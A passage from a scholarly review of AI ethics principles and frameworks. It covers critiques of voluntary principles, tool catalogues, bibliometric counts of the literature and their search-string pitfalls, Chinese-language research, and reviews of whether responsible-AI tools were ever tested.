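He calls the principles meaningless because their key terms are so open that companies can define them to suit products they have already planned. Under one set of principles, from Montreal, AI should promote the well-being of all sentient creatures. Computing helps people communicate and trade, but its carbon emissions harm other creatures, and the principle doesn't specify which matters more. "Sustainability" is also open enough that oil and gas companies use it to promote AI.

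Munn calls principles "isolated" because developers study and work in places where ethics counts for little. He cites a survey of 12 university curricula in Australia, which found that they covered professional conduct but included little about the good of society. He also cites interviews by Vakkuri and colleagues at five companies developing AI. All the interviewees said ethics was important, but all answered no when asked whether their development practices took it into account. Five companies is a small sample, but these answers concern real work, unlike the answers to the ACM vignettes.

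"Toothless" means nothing happens to those who break the principles. Munn's example is the outside council Google announced in 2019 to check its projects against its AI principles. The council would have had no power to stop a project.

Munn's claim that principles are dangerous depends on his argument that writing them diverts limited money and expertise from more effective work. He doesn't estimate how much is diverted, and it is far from obvious that a philosopher who stopped drafting principles would start auditing software. Munn also raises a more plausible version of the worry, that companies use voluntary ethics to put off legislation.

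His alternatives also rely on the kind of principles he attacks. He recommends an auditing procedure by Raji and colleagues, in which developers check at each stage how well their work matches the organisation's principles. He ends by suggesting that professional societies exert influence through codes of conduct, although he earlier cites the ACM experiment as evidence that such a code made no difference. Munn has a good case that principles achieve little on their own, but his proposals suggest that principles can be useful when someone checks compliance.

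Ratti replies that critics such as Munn judge one kind of work by the aims of another. He distinguishes three kinds of AI ethics, which a bank's mortgage software can illustrate:

- "Ethics and AI" compares what a system does with values that society already holds. It might ask whether rejected applicants have a right to an explanation.
- "Ethics in AI" builds values into the system. It might ask which measure of fairness the software should satisfy.
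- "Ethics of AI" studies how a system and its surroundings affect each other. It might ask what happens to applicants whose lives differ from those the designers had in mind.

For the last kind, Ratti discusses a widely used health-risk algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. The algorithm used spending on health care as a sign of illness. That works for people who can get care, but because access to care is unequal, the algorithm wrongly rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. Someone who did not know about the unequal access could not have found the problem from the list of values or the code.

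Lists of principles belong to "ethics and AI". Ratti argues that people follow rules but must weigh principles against one another. He compares principles to a constitution, which gives general direction and leaves communities to write more specific standards. Critics who complain that a principle doesn't tell a programmer what to do are therefore expecting it to work as a rule.

Ratti's argument is a good defence of documents that aim only to orient a debate. It is a weaker defence of those that offer practical guidance, and Mittelstadt's complaint was that AI ethics initiatives promise to guide action but give few specific recommendations. Framework papers are especially open to this complaint because they offer a structure for organisations to follow, and readers may fairly ask whether they can follow it. Ratti also assumes that communities will turn principles into standards, but apparently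 nobody had done so in the five companies that Vakkuri's team visited.

### Too many declarations

Floridi instead criticises the quantity of documents, and his complaint concerns international declarations much more than journal papers. In November 2023, 28 governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. Summits in Seoul and Paris produced further non-binding statements, and 88 countries and international organisations adopted another in New Delhi in 2026.

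He argues that a non-binding declaration influences people only if they expect its authors to act on it. Each time a declaration announces something historic and nothing enforceable follows, people expect less of the next one. He calls this "normative inflation", by analogy with a central bank that prints money faster than the economy grows. He also compares it with Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf, except that the warnings about AI are true, and people stop listening because they have learned that nobody will act.

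To separate useful declarations from empty ones, Floridi distinguishes "iterative" soft law, which prepares the way for binding rules, from "substitutive" soft law, which takes their place. There is a risk of circularity here. If any declaration that leads to a law counts as iterative, substitutive ones can never lead to a law, whatever happens. He partly avoids the problem by listing four features that a reader can look for while a text is still in draft:

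- an expiry date or a scheduled review
- a timetable for a binding instrument to follow
- specific responsibilities for named actors
- some duty to monitor or report

He uses this test to class UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi statements as substitutive. Only the OECD's principles arguably count as iterative, because the organisation's existing peer review system supports them. He doesn't apply the test to the texts behind the EU AI Act, though doing so would be a useful check because their outcome is known.

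The evidence for the mechanism is indirect. Psychologists have found that people pay less attention to repeated warnings when nothing follows, and Floridi sees the same pattern in the technology industry's attempts to regulate itself between 2004 and 2019. He discloses that he advised or belonged to the initiatives he names. He does not measure how seriously governments or companies took each successive declaration. He says his argument would be refuted by evidence that successive declarations made binding agreements more likely.

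The argument applies only partly to academic publishing. People who write journal articles don't promise to enforce anything, so readers can't lose faith in such a promise. But Floridi also mentions the economist George Akerlof's analysis of markets where buyers discount all products because they can't tell good ones from bad. A hospital manager who finds 50 similar frameworks and can't tell which ones anybody has tried has the same problem, and may reasonably ignore them all. Floridi also holds scholars partly responsible when they lend their prestige to repeated rounds of drafting.

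Floridi's emphasis has changed since 2019, when he and Cowls welcomed the overlap between lists of principles. He now calls the convergence misleading, because governments agree on the topics but not on who should enforce what.

### Authors turn to tools

Academics can't license developers or fine companies, but they can design methods, and many responded to the criticism by doing so. Methods were one of the four conditions that Mittelstadt argued were missing. The common diagnosis was that principles gave developers aims but no way to achieve them. Research on AI governance inside organisations had the same weakness. It was mostly conceptual and offered little evidence about how organisations put governance into effect or whether ethical principles made a difference there.

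Three reviews examined the growing number of tools. In 2020, Jessica Morley and colleagues sorted tools by five principles and by stage of software development. They found that the tools were concentrated on explaining what a finished model had done, and that most gave developers little help in using them. In 2022, Jacqui Ayling and Adriane Chapman compared AI ethics tools with older impact assessment and auditing practices in fields such as environmental protection and finance. Few of the tools involved the people affected by a system or included any outside check. Erich Prem's 2023 review of more than 100 frameworks, process models and tools found a concentration on explicability, fairness, privacy and accountability. Authors often proposed software for those issues but tended to propose more frameworks and guidelines for broader ones.

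Morley also worked on "ethics as a service", a proposal that Munn describes. It would spread the work of applying ethics across an independent multidisciplinary board, a code that people develop together, and AI practitioners, so no programmer would have to interpret the principles alone. But Mittelstadt had warned that outside academia such efforts compete with deadlines and profit. Consulting those affected and settling disputes about what "fair" means takes time and money, and a company may drop the effort when it becomes inconvenient.

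Wang and Blok (2025) objected to the practical turn itself. In *Why putting artificial intelligence ethics into practice is not enough*, they argue that work on individual systems can neglect structural problems. For instance, a bank's loan software could treat every applicant consistently in a town where one group has had much less chance to build up savings. This is a reasonable point, close to Munn's call to look at wider systems of power. Their remedy is another conceptual framework, with multiple levels for analysing both the system and the structures around it. A practical method for designers and policymakers is still to come.

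### The hourglass model, layer by layer

*Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2022) presents the hourglass model of organisational AI governance, one of the better-known frameworks from this period. The model is for organisations that develop or use AI and has three layers. Requirements enter at the wide top, pass through the narrow middle, and spread out into many tasks at the bottom.

The top, or environmental, layer covers the outside influences on an organisation: laws, ethical guidelines, and pressure from groups such as customers and the public. For the hospital that wants to buy X-ray software, these would include the EU AI Act, guidance from medical bodies, and patients' expectations. Under this layer, the hospital needs to know what others require of it, but it gets no guidance on what to do when those requirements conflict. As a description, the layer is hard to dispute and needs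 little evidence beyond the laws and guidelines themselves.

In the middle, organisational layer, managers align the use of AI with the organisation's strategy and values. The hospital's board might decide that software may flag suspicious scans but that a radiologist must make every diagnosis. The layer rests on the assumption that such decisions shape what happens on the ward. Confirming this would require observing organisations from the inside, and Munn's account of company culture gives some reason to doubt it.

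The bottom layer concerns each AI system and contains most of the practical work. The authors list operational governance processes, describe each task in an appendix, and connect the tasks to the stages of a system's life, which makes the model more specific than a diagram with three labels. The hospital would have to assign people to check the data, test the software, document the results and watch for errors after installation. The authors say that the link to life cycles helps people focus on the relevant issues at the right time. Researchers could test this prediction by comparing when faults are discovered at hospitals that use the model and at similar ones that do not.

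The paper describes the model as an overview and a starting point for decision-makers, and says that researchers and organisations still need to work out how to put it into practice. Adopters therefore get a useful list of things to consider, but should not treat it as a procedure with a known effect.

Later authors can build on such a model without learning whether it works. In *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, Catapang (2026) summarises the hourglass model in one sentence, as a structure that passes governance requirements down to every stage of development, and cites no results from its use. He then proposes a framework that draws on such models and adds environmental limits. Before moving to the next stage of development, an AI system must meet the thresholds at three "gates": one for measured performance and safety, one for legal and procedural requirements, and one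 for carbon and water use.

Catapang also leaves the testing for later, but he sets out an evaluation protocol that fixes the criteria for success in advance, so that nobody can adjust the thresholds after seeing the results. Readers can therefore tell what would count as failure, which they can't do from the usual closing call for "future empirical research."

### The OECD's catalogue of tools

By the middle of the 2020s, many tools were available. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. It held 938 tools on 17 July 2025, when Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) collected their data for *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*. The catalogue includes software, training material, and procedural aids such as checklists and assessment frameworks. Some entries may have begun as framework papers, but the figures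 describe this mixed collection, not the academic literature.

Transparency was the most common objective, followed by fairness and robustness (whether a system keeps working properly under changed or difficult conditions). Far fewer tools dealt with explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability. Papademas and colleagues suggest that developers have concentrated on what is easiest to measure and what regulators and the public demand. This explanation is plausible, but the counts cannot confirm it.

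The shortage of tools for explainability is surprising, since Morley and Prem had both found a concentration on explicability. Much of the conflict may come from the labels, because Floridi and Cowls's explicability includes transparency, which the OECD lists separately from explainability. Papademas and colleagues used the OECD's labels without recoding any entries. A program that shows which facts led to a loan refusal could reasonably be listed under transparency or explainability, so the same decision that changed the rankings of principles may have produced part of this gap.

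Educational tools were the least common type, which Papademas and colleagues take as support for Munn's view that developers work in an ethical vacuum. But the number of tools is a poor measure of how much training people receive. One course may have thousands of students while a software package has few downloads, and many university courses may never appear in a catalogue of tools.

The catalogue also contained 24 trust or quality marks, which certify that an AI system or an organisation meets certain criteria. These schemes focused mostly on testing finished systems and monitoring them in use, and much less on planning, design and data collection. A late check suits a hospital that buys finished X-ray software, because the hospital can only inspect the product. But a developer may learn from a late check that the training images came from too narrow a group of patients, when starting again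 is already expensive. With only 24 schemes, a few additions could change the pattern.

The marks were mainly for data scientists, developers and business leaders, and seldom for policymakers or public bodies. Papademas and colleagues recommend independent audits and a link between the marks and legal or contractual requirements. Without that link, a company that expects to fail can choose not to apply.

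## How large the literature is, by discipline and language

The OECD's catalogue counts tools, while counts of academic articles come from bibliometric studies, which count and map publications from their database records, usually without anyone reading the articles. These studies cover all kinds of work on AI ethics or responsible AI, from philosophical essays to papers on algorithms. That work includes framework papers, but none of the studies below counts them separately, so the totals show the size of the wider literature rather than the number of frameworks.

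### How a bibliometric study is made

Most studies start from Web of Science or Scopus, two commercial indexes of academic publications. Each record holds an article's title, abstract, keywords, authors and their institutions, and usually its reference list. The researcher writes a search string, a set of words joined by AND and OR, and chooses which parts of the record to search. An asterisk stands for any ending, so "ethic*" finds both "ethics" and "ethical". The researcher then filters the results by date, language and type of publication, and removes duplicates.

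*Charting the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Qiu, Cheng and Huang, 2025) searched Web of Science for records with both "artificial intelligen*" and "ethic*" in the title, abstract or keywords. Restricting the results to English-language articles from 2015 to 2025 left 6,084.

Software then turns the records into maps. On a keyword map, a line joins two keywords that occur in the same article, and the line gets thicker as more articles use both. On a co-citation map, a line joins two works that a third work cites. The software places strongly linked items close together and colours them by cluster, and the researchers decide what each cluster is about.

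Researchers who map the literature also make many smaller decisions. For *Ethics and privacy of artificial intelligence*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2021) extracted 93,364 terms from the titles and abstracts of 4,375 records. They removed noise and merged synonyms, which left 52,054 terms, then used only the 2,163 that occurred in more than two articles. The finished tree of topics has 71 entries. A different synonym list or threshold could have produced another tree from the same articles.

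### How the search determines the total

Published totals for what sounds like one subject range from 234 to 17,799. The smallest is from *Bibliometric insights into artificial intelligence's ethical and social dynamics* (Korobkova, Masalimova and colleagues, 2025). *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Ethics* (Güler, 2026) analysed 1,307 documents, and *Ethical and social dynamics in artificial intelligence and society* (Tararina, Gorshkova and colleagues, 2026) found about 10,000 records in each of two databases. The largest total is from *Responsible AI* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024).

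| Study | Records | Database and period | What the search looked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2021) | 4,375, of which 3,259 in a more selective subset | Web of Science, to October 2020 | "Artificial intelligence" or "big data", with any of 14 terms such as "ethic*", "crimin*" and "liabilit*" |
| Zhang and colleagues (2024) | 17,799 | Scopus and Web of Science, January 2015 to October 2023 | Any of 14 terms such as "fair*", "safety" and "security" in titles or keywords; AI subject categories; English only |
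| Qiu and colleagues | 6,084 | Web of Science, 2015 to 2025 | "Artificial intelligen*" and "ethic*"; English only |
| Tararina and colleagues | 10,500 and 9,860 | Web of Science and Scopus, 2020 to March 2025 | "Artificial intelligence", "AI" or "chatbot*", with words for ethics, morality or social effects; English only |
| Güler | 1,307 | Web of Science, 2010 to 2024 | AI, ethics and education |
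| Korobkova and colleagues | 234 | Scopus, to 2024 | Phrases such as "AI ethics" and "social impact of AI", with a check of titles and abstracts |

Two of these studies searched Web of Science at about the same time. Tararina and colleagues covered about half as many years as Qiu and colleagues but found 73% more records. Their search included the abbreviation "AI" and articles on morality or social impact that never mention ethics. Both choices are defensible, since many relevant articles use "AI" and "moral", but a broader search also brings in more irrelevant articles, partly because "AI" can stand for other terms, such as artificial insemination.

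The figure of 17,799 describes a different set of papers, those from AI journals and conferences whose titles or keywords contain words such as "reliab*", "bias" or "discriminat*". The search string printed in the 2024 study has no word for ethics, and several of these words have technical meanings. A "discriminative" model, for example, learns to tell categories apart, and a paper about one may not mention unfair treatment. The string also contains the misspelling "transparan*", which would not find "transparency". If the researchers typed it that way into the databases, they missed articles on one of the most common principles in the field.

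Zhang and colleagues also looked more closely at the 380 articles that explicitly use the term "responsible AI", about 2% of the larger number. These articles are the better starting point for estimating how many academics write about responsible AI under that name, while the larger number suits questions about how much technical work touches on properties such as safety and fairness.

The choice of search terms can even produce a review's findings. In 2021, the team left "privacy" out of the search string because it would have brought in many technical cybersecurity records with no ethical content. In 2024, they included both "privacy" and "security", and then reported a strong focus on privacy and security studies. The literature may have that focus, but searching for those two words would produce it anyway.

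Search dates can also distort growth rates. Tararina and colleagues searched on 9 March 2025, so their data for 2025 cover only about ten weeks. They compare 2020 with this partial year, report annual growth of 10.62% in Web of Science and 9.43% in Scopus, and conclude that the literature is growing faster in Web of Science. From 2020 to 2024, the last full year, the number of articles grew by about 60% a year in Web of Science and 62% in Scopus, so growth was slightly faster in Scopus. Most of the increase came in 2024, when the count more than doubled in each database.

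Qiu and colleagues report that the number of articles per year rose from 11 in 2017 to 84 in 2021, which is hard to reconcile with their total of 6,084. If no year before 2022 had more than 84 articles, about 5,500 would have to date from 2022 to early 2025. Tararina and colleagues' broader search of the same database found 1,086 articles for 2021. Qiu and colleagues' annual figures probably describe a different set of records or contain a mistake.

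### Which disciplines the articles come from

Research on AI ethics is spread widely across disciplines. Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied 3,259 AI ethics articles, which appeared in 1,936 journals, proceedings and magazines. These publications covered 199 of the 254 subject categories in Web of Science, which assigns each journal to one or more categories. Zhang and colleagues identified computer science, business and management, medicine and law as the leading communities.

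The count of 199 categories shows how widely the subject reaches, but little about how much each discipline writes on it. A single article adds all of its journal's categories to the count. Publications averaged fewer than two articles each, so many categories probably rest on very few papers. The search also accepted "big data" in place of AI and "crimin*" in place of ethics, so a paper on crime statistics could have added a category.

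The largest category in Qiu and colleagues' figures, computer science with a focus on AI, had 562 articles, or about 9% of the total. Education, ethics, information systems and general medicine were also among the main contributors. No single discipline dominates, which helps explain why authors often propose a framework without citing a similar one from another field.

The ranking of journals needs more caution. *AI & Society*, which publishes on the social effects of AI, comes first with 220 articles. *BMJ Open*, a general medical journal, comes second with 98. It publishes many protocols (detailed plans for medical studies), whose abstracts have a standard heading, "Ethics and dissemination", for matters such as ethical approval. A plan to test X-ray software on patients would therefore match the search even if it did not cover the ethics of AI. Many of the 98 articles may be of this kind.

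Tararina and colleagues list a remote sensing journal among the most influential sources in AI ethics, with 31 articles in Web of Science. Their top-ranked author in that database is a specialist in satellite images. The likely reason is that researchers' acknowledgements name a German Earth observation laboratory whose full name includes the words "Reasoning, Uncertainties, Ethics and Beyond". The search term "moral*" may also have matched the surname of a researcher, Moral-García, who stands out in the Web of Science network but not in the Scopus one. Such matches would occur if the Web of Science search covered every part of the record, but the paper does not specify which parts it covered.

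The team interprets such gaps as differences between the databases. The Technical University of Munich has 357 articles in Web of Science and 92 in Scopus, and the University of Granada ranks fourth in Web of Science but outside the top ten in Scopus. The team concludes that Web of Science represents German technical universities more fairly. That conclusion is wrong if accidental matches partly explain these universities' ranks. The study lists relevance to the ethics or social effects of AI as a condition for inclusion, but the totals it analyses are the same as those left after duplicates were removed. Reading a random sample of 100 articles would have given an estimate of how many did not belong, with little effort.

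Filters can also remove a discipline's main output. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, but Qiu and colleagues kept only records that Web of Science labels as articles. The omission is large because the two main AI ethics conferences have published 1,775 papers since 2018.

### What counts and maps cannot show

Database records seldom show whether an article is conceptual or empirical. Web of Science has labels for articles, reviews and conference papers, but none for papers that propose a framework or papers that test one. The usual records are therefore not enough to determine how much of this literature rests on argument alone, which is the most important question here.

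Korobkova and colleagues write that the literature has moved from conceptual debate to more empirical work, while Tararina and colleagues write that research "mostly remains conceptual", citing a 2021 study of AI ethics in business. Neither team classified its articles by method, so neither claim comes from its own data. Malja and Afrasiabi (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and society*, did sort studies by methodology, but covered only 91. Samples classified this way are usually small because someone has to read at least the abstract of each study to tell, for example, a survey of hospital managers from an essay about them.

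Tararina and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not address the content or rigour of individual studies, so it also cannot measure quality. Citation counts are the nearest substitute, but they measure attention. They also vary by database. For example, one widely cited article on ChatGPT has 1,204 citations in Web of Science and 1,791 in Scopus. To judge quality, people have to read each framework and assess it against stated criteria, as some health researchers have done.

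The central positions of "human" and "article" in the Scopus keyword map more likely reflect the large amount of medical research in Scopus than a greater focus on interaction between humans and AI. Scopus adds indexing terms to many medical records. "Human", "female" and "aged" describe whom a study was about, and "article" is the type of publication. Tararina and colleagues infer the focus on interaction from "human" and "article", though they also conclude from other terms in the same cluster that Scopus contains a lot of medical research.

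Floridi has a "betweenness" of zero on their map of co-authors, meaning that no shortest path between two other authors runs through him. They conclude that he works in isolation from other research groups, but a score of zero can also mean that his co-authors are already connected to one another, or that the people who link him to other groups are not on the map. "Wang, Y.", with 86 articles in Web of Science, is at the centre of the same network. This is a common surname with a single initial, so the entry probably combines several people. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem in their 2024 study by taking author data from OpenAlex, an open index designed to distinguish people with the same name.

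### Two similar studies in one journal

Bibliometric papers on AI ethics may also be becoming formulaic. Recent ones report publications per year, then the leading countries, journals and authors, then a map of keywords. They typically conclude that the field is growing and interdisciplinary, with generative AI as an emerging theme. A researcher with access to a database and free software can produce most of the figures quickly.

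Two of the studies in the table, by Korobkova and colleagues (15 December 2025) and Tararina and colleagues (25 April 2026), appeared in the *Online Journal of Communication and Media Technologies*. Both have "ethical and social dynamics" in the title.

| | Korobkova and colleagues | Tararina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Seven, with Korobkova first | Seven, with Korobkova last |
| Data | 234 publications from Scopus | 10,500 records from Web of Science and 9,860 from Scopus |
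| Period | 2014 to 2024 in the abstract, 2012 to 2024 in the results | 2020 to March 2025 |
| Search | Some keywords, no full string | Full string and date of search |
| Mapping software | VOSviewer | Bibliometrix |
| Access to data | On request | On request |

The two papers share only one author, Korobkova, and both credit her with work on the methodology. Their broad conclusions are much the same. Output is rising, the United States and Britain are among the leaders, privacy and fairness remain central, and ChatGPT is a new theme. Both call for work across disciplines and for more attention to the Global South.

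The papers are not duplicates, and their data differ on two points. In the earlier study, the number of Scopus publications fell from 69 in 2023 to 47 in 2024, while in the later one it rose from 1,947 to 4,254. The earlier study's list of leading countries includes India, Italy and France but not China, which the later study ranks third in both databases. The earlier study includes only 234 publications, so a few choices about what to include could have caused either difference.

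Tararina and colleagues do not cite the earlier paper, so they do not explain these contradictions. The earlier paper came out a month after they submitted their manuscript, but four months before the journal accepted it. Their article still describes bibliometric work that covers AI ethics and social dynamics together as scarce.

The earlier paper has more basic problems. Its abstract includes the unfinished sentence "Therefore, the present work contributes to the." Several passages use phrases such as "your bibliometric results" and "your data", as if written to someone other than the reader. These phrases could have come from a colleague's notes, a reviewer's suggestions or a chatbot's answer, and the text does not show which. The earlier paper has no statement about AI use, whereas Tararina and colleagues disclose that they used Claude, a language model, to correct grammar and improve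 flow.

The paper's substantive errors matter more than its slips. Korobkova and colleagues report that keywords such as "machine learning" and "privacy" have some of the highest Cohen's kappa coefficients. Kappa measures agreement between two raters, so a single keyword cannot have a kappa coefficient. They also discuss rising modularity, a measure of how cleanly a network divides into clusters, but give no modularity scores in the results section. A reader who knew the methods could have caught both problems without the data.

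A bibliometric study that gives its full search string and date is easier to repeat than most framework papers, and the later study at least gives both, so it would be unfair to dismiss the whole genre on this evidence. Repeating a study can be useful when the new one explains why its numbers differ from the old ones. Without that explanation, the only reason to prefer one set of figures is that its search is documented.

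### A comparison of AI ethics and AI safety papers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied how research on AI ethics relates to research on AI safety, which deals with failures, misuse and loss of control of AI systems. For ethics, they took every paper since 2018 from the two main conferences: 833 from one run by the associations AAAI and ACM, and 942 from the ACM's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they extended an earlier collection with papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints, to reach 1,780 papers.

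Selecting papers by conference avoids stray matches, because anyone can check whether a paper appeared at a given conference. But it excludes every journal article on ethics, including all of *AI & Society*. The two collections are similar in size, but this doesn't show that the two fields are equally large, because the collections used different selection rules.

In the study, ethics papers concentrate on injustice and on harms that AI already causes, while safety papers try to anticipate risks from capabilities that AI systems may develop. Both fields are concerned with transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. To measure how far the fields engage with each other, the researchers had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, give each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it discusses the other field's positions and one for how far it combines the two fields' ideas. By these scores,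 95.4% of the papers hardly engage with the other field.

The researchers checked the model by scoring 272 papers themselves: the 172 it had first placed in the rarer categories and 100 chosen at random from the large group. Cohen's kappa between the researchers and the model was a modest 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where the scores differed, the researchers read the model's explanations and changed their own scores if they were convinced, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The first two figures are a better guide to the model's reliability, because the researchers had already seen its answers when they revised their scores.

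Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh published their labelled data and code, so readers can examine these weaknesses. Their labels cover risks, remedies and engagement, so they cannot be used to count how many of the 3,555 papers propose a framework. Another team could add a label for that, and another for whether the authors tested their proposal, without rebuilding the collection.

### Articles in Chinese databases

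Counts based on Web of Science and Scopus cover only part of what Chinese academics write. In *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (2024), Junhua Zhu reviewed which issues Chinese academics raise, which solutions they prefer, and who is doing the writing. The academics' concerns about the near future mostly resemble those in international guidelines. Their views on the long-term effects of AI differ significantly, and Zhu says these differences need further discussion in their cultural context.

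Zhu also found that Chinese scholars seem to prefer binding regulation to weak ethical guidelines. Western critics such as Mittelstadt and Munn have made a similar case against voluntary principles, so someone who reads only English could easily mistake this for a mainly Western argument. Men and scholars at elite universities dominated the Chinese discussion, although Zhu doubts that this is unique to China.

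*Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics* (Jiang, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, used computational methods to compare a larger number of articles between China and the EU, between the social and natural sciences, and before and after 2020. Jiang collected 844 articles by authors at Chinese institutions from CNKI, China's main academic database, and 598 English-language articles by authors at EU institutions from Web of Science, all dating from 2015 to 2024.

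Jiang gave each article to the language model GPT-4o-mini and asked which topics on a list the article discussed. The list covered ethical issues, proposed remedies and the people or bodies involved. This is called zero-shot classification because the model gets instructions but no worked examples. The method is quick, but it would miss any concern that earlier authors had not named, because the model checks only for topics on the list.

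To check the model, Jiang annotated 78 of the articles by hand, compared the model's answers with these annotations, and identified topics and groups of articles on which the model did worse. The thesis then uses the annotations to adjust the model's counts for the errors in the sample. This is better than using the raw counts, but the 78 articles are only 5% of the total, and region, subject and period divide them into eight groups. An even split would leave about ten articles per group, so one unusual article could noticeably change its group's correction.

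### The language of an article and the country of its authors

Bibliometric studies assign an article to a country by the address of the author's institution, not by its language. An article in English by a researcher at a Beijing institution therefore counts as Chinese, whatever the researcher's nationality. Zhang and colleagues (2021) ranked China third in the world, with 266 records in Web of Science. That index is dominated by English, and the count leaves out nearly everything in CNKI.

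Jiang's comparison mixes differences in region with differences in intended readership. The Chinese articles come from CNKI, a domestic database, and the European ones from an international, English-language collection. Neither set includes articles by Chinese teams in English-language journals or German-language articles for German lawyers. If the two sets emphasise different issues, the cause could be the region, or it could be that people write differently for readers at home and abroad. Comparing the CNKI articles with English-language ones from Chinese institutions would help to separate these explanations.

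An English-only search can find the review of 200 AI guidelines by Corrêa and colleagues, a largely Brazilian team, because it was published in English, but it would miss an article in Portuguese on how Brazilian courts should use AI. Brazil and Indonesia are two of the most populous countries in the world, but neither is among the 15 most productive countries in the 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues. Researchers there may write less about the subject, or publish in places that Web of Science covers poorly. A search of SciELO, which indexes journals from Latin America and elsewhere, or of Garuda, Indonesia's national index, would help show which. For Turkey, Güler recommends that future studies also use the national database of theses.

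The choice of search terms also affects how countries rank. Russia ranks 13th in the same study, with 77 records, and the *Russian Journal of Criminology* supplied 12 of the articles in the collection. Since the search accepted any article on AI or big data that contained "crimin*", Russia's rank may partly reflect its criminologists' interest in the technology.

At least three of the six studies in the first table kept only articles in English. Dropping that filter would recover some of the missing work, because many journals in other languages print an English abstract that an English search can match. To find articles that have no English abstract, or that appear in journals the database does not index, a researcher needs a local database and search terms in the local language. A literal translation of "accountability" may not be the word that lawyers in another country use.

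The size of the gap is unknown. Jiang's 844 articles equal about 14% of Qiu and colleagues' total, but the two searches used different rules, and the 844 are a selection from one country. When framework authors search only in English, find the same five principles everywhere and call the result a global consensus, they leave out many of the people who might disagree. Including them takes less labour than it used to. Jiang used a small language model to classify 1,442 articles from two regions, although a person still had to read the 78 articles in the check.

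## 2023 to 2026: Checking whether the tools had been tested

Publication databases do not record whether anyone has tried out a proposal, so researchers have to read the documents to find out. Two teams did this for responsible AI tools. Berman and colleagues read a small set closely to learn how toolmakers evaluate their work. Kuehnert and colleagues sorted a larger set of tools by whether the documentation mentioned any check.

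### From 243 tools to 37 publications

Berman and colleagues searched between October and December 2022. They took tools from five earlier reviews, used that list to design a keyword search of the ACM's digital library, and ended up with 243 tools, each with at least one publication about it. One author then removed 98 of them:

- 35 low-level formalisations, such as a method for balancing accuracy against bias, which practitioners could not use directly
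- 17 high-level frameworks, principles or guidelines
- 15 conceptual contributions, such as a proposal for a windfall tax on technology firms
- 14 information services and six organisations, which were not tools
- seven tools that had disappeared or required a commercial licence
- four tools whose creators did not describe them as addressing responsible AI

The remaining 145 were too many to read closely. Two authors picked 27 that differed in type, maker, stage of development and evidence of use, and the team analysed 37 publications about them. Companies had made 15 of the 27, and ten were software packages.

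Because the team picked these tools for variety, its counts cannot be used to estimate rates across the field. The team also used only public documents in English, so it would have missed any evaluation that a company kept private.

| Kind of evaluation | Publications |
|---|---|
| Workshop | 9 |
| Worked example | 7 |
| Survey after another activity | 7 |
| Illustrative case study | 4 |
| Developers' own experience | 3 |
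| Interview in which people think aloud while using the tool | 3 |
| Separate survey | 3 |
| Watching and questioning people as they work | 2 |
| Focus group | 2 |
| Other interviews | 2 |

Some publications appear in several rows of the table. If each is counted once, 15 involved participants and 13 had only an example, a case study or the developers' own experience. The other nine are missing from the table, although the article mentions interviews in at least three of them.

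Most of these evaluations tested usability. Only four publications discussed effectiveness directly, and only two of those studied it. Both examined the "initial effectiveness" of a workshop guide, one in a classroom and the other in pilot workshops. A third asserted that its guide was effective without testing it, and the fourth noted that user-focused measures capture only part of what makes a project succeed. Even the two studies don't show whether a guide changes what people build, because people can learn a lot in a workshop and still build the same product afterward.

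Usability tests are still worth running. In one, almost half the participants could not work out from the tool alone what the model had done, which its makers needed to know before anyone relied on the tool. But ease of use can conflict with a tool's purpose. Many toolmakers wanted their tools to fit into existing routines, while many tools are meant to interrupt those routines. According to one evaluation comparing an automated tool with an interactive one, automation saved time but might leave users with a poorer understanding because they explored less.

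The evaluators often called their tests "realistic" or "real world". Several used public datasets, such as US census data from 1994, and some recruited only within their own company. In one study, each participant played the team's decision-maker and reviewed a notebook of an imaginary colleague's analysis, so nobody had to persuade a manager, which may be the hardest step at work. An engineer who finds a documentation template easy to use in a study may also never get the time to fill it in at work.

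### What counted as a check

Kuehnert and colleagues searched Scopus and Google Scholar for phrases such as "responsible AI auditing" and collected the top 100 papers for each. After removing duplicates, they had 1,313 papers, and they added the tools covered in five earlier reviews. Many papers were about using AI for a task, such as financial auditing, rather than auditing AI, and excluding these left 416. The team then kept the 226 tools that offered a concrete method, such as code or a questionnaire, and specified who should use it or which stage of development it addressed.

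The paper looked at 226 tools for any sign that their makers had checked usability or effectiveness, and found one for 82 of them (36.3%). It gives the number with no such sign as 151, but 226 minus 82 is 144, which matches the paper's own figure of 63.7%.

A tool could pass this test easily because hypothetical case studies counted. The team classed model cards, which are short documents that describe what an AI model is for and how well it performs, as validated based on two hypothetical case studies. Later research, which Kuehnert and colleagues cite, found that the cards' emphasis on accuracy led people to overlook other harms that could matter more to affected communities. People who invent a case choose which harms it contains, so they are unlikely to discover one they had not thought of.

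Kuehnert and colleagues do not report how many of the 82 checks were hypothetical, so the share of tools whose documentation reports a trial with real users is below 36.3%, and possibly far below. However, they counted only checks mentioned in a tool's own documentation, so a tool that outsiders tested later could still count as unvalidated. They defend this rule by suggesting that busy organisations won't search for further evidence, which is plausible, though they offer it as a hypothesis.

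Their alphas of 0.883 for lifecycle stages and 0.824 for roles came from the small subset of tools that two authors both labelled. They divided up the remaining tools and labelled them individually. They report no alpha for whether a tool had been validated, although the 36.3% depends entirely on that label. Careful readers could also disagree about it. If a manual walks through an imaginary loan application, one reader may see a hypothetical case study and another may see instructions.

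The checks concentrated on technical work. Of the 82 validated tools, 78.0% addressed developers and eight (9.8%) addressed the communities that AI systems affect. Only 17.1% dealt with the first question an organisation faces, whether an AI system is worth having.

### What both reviews left out

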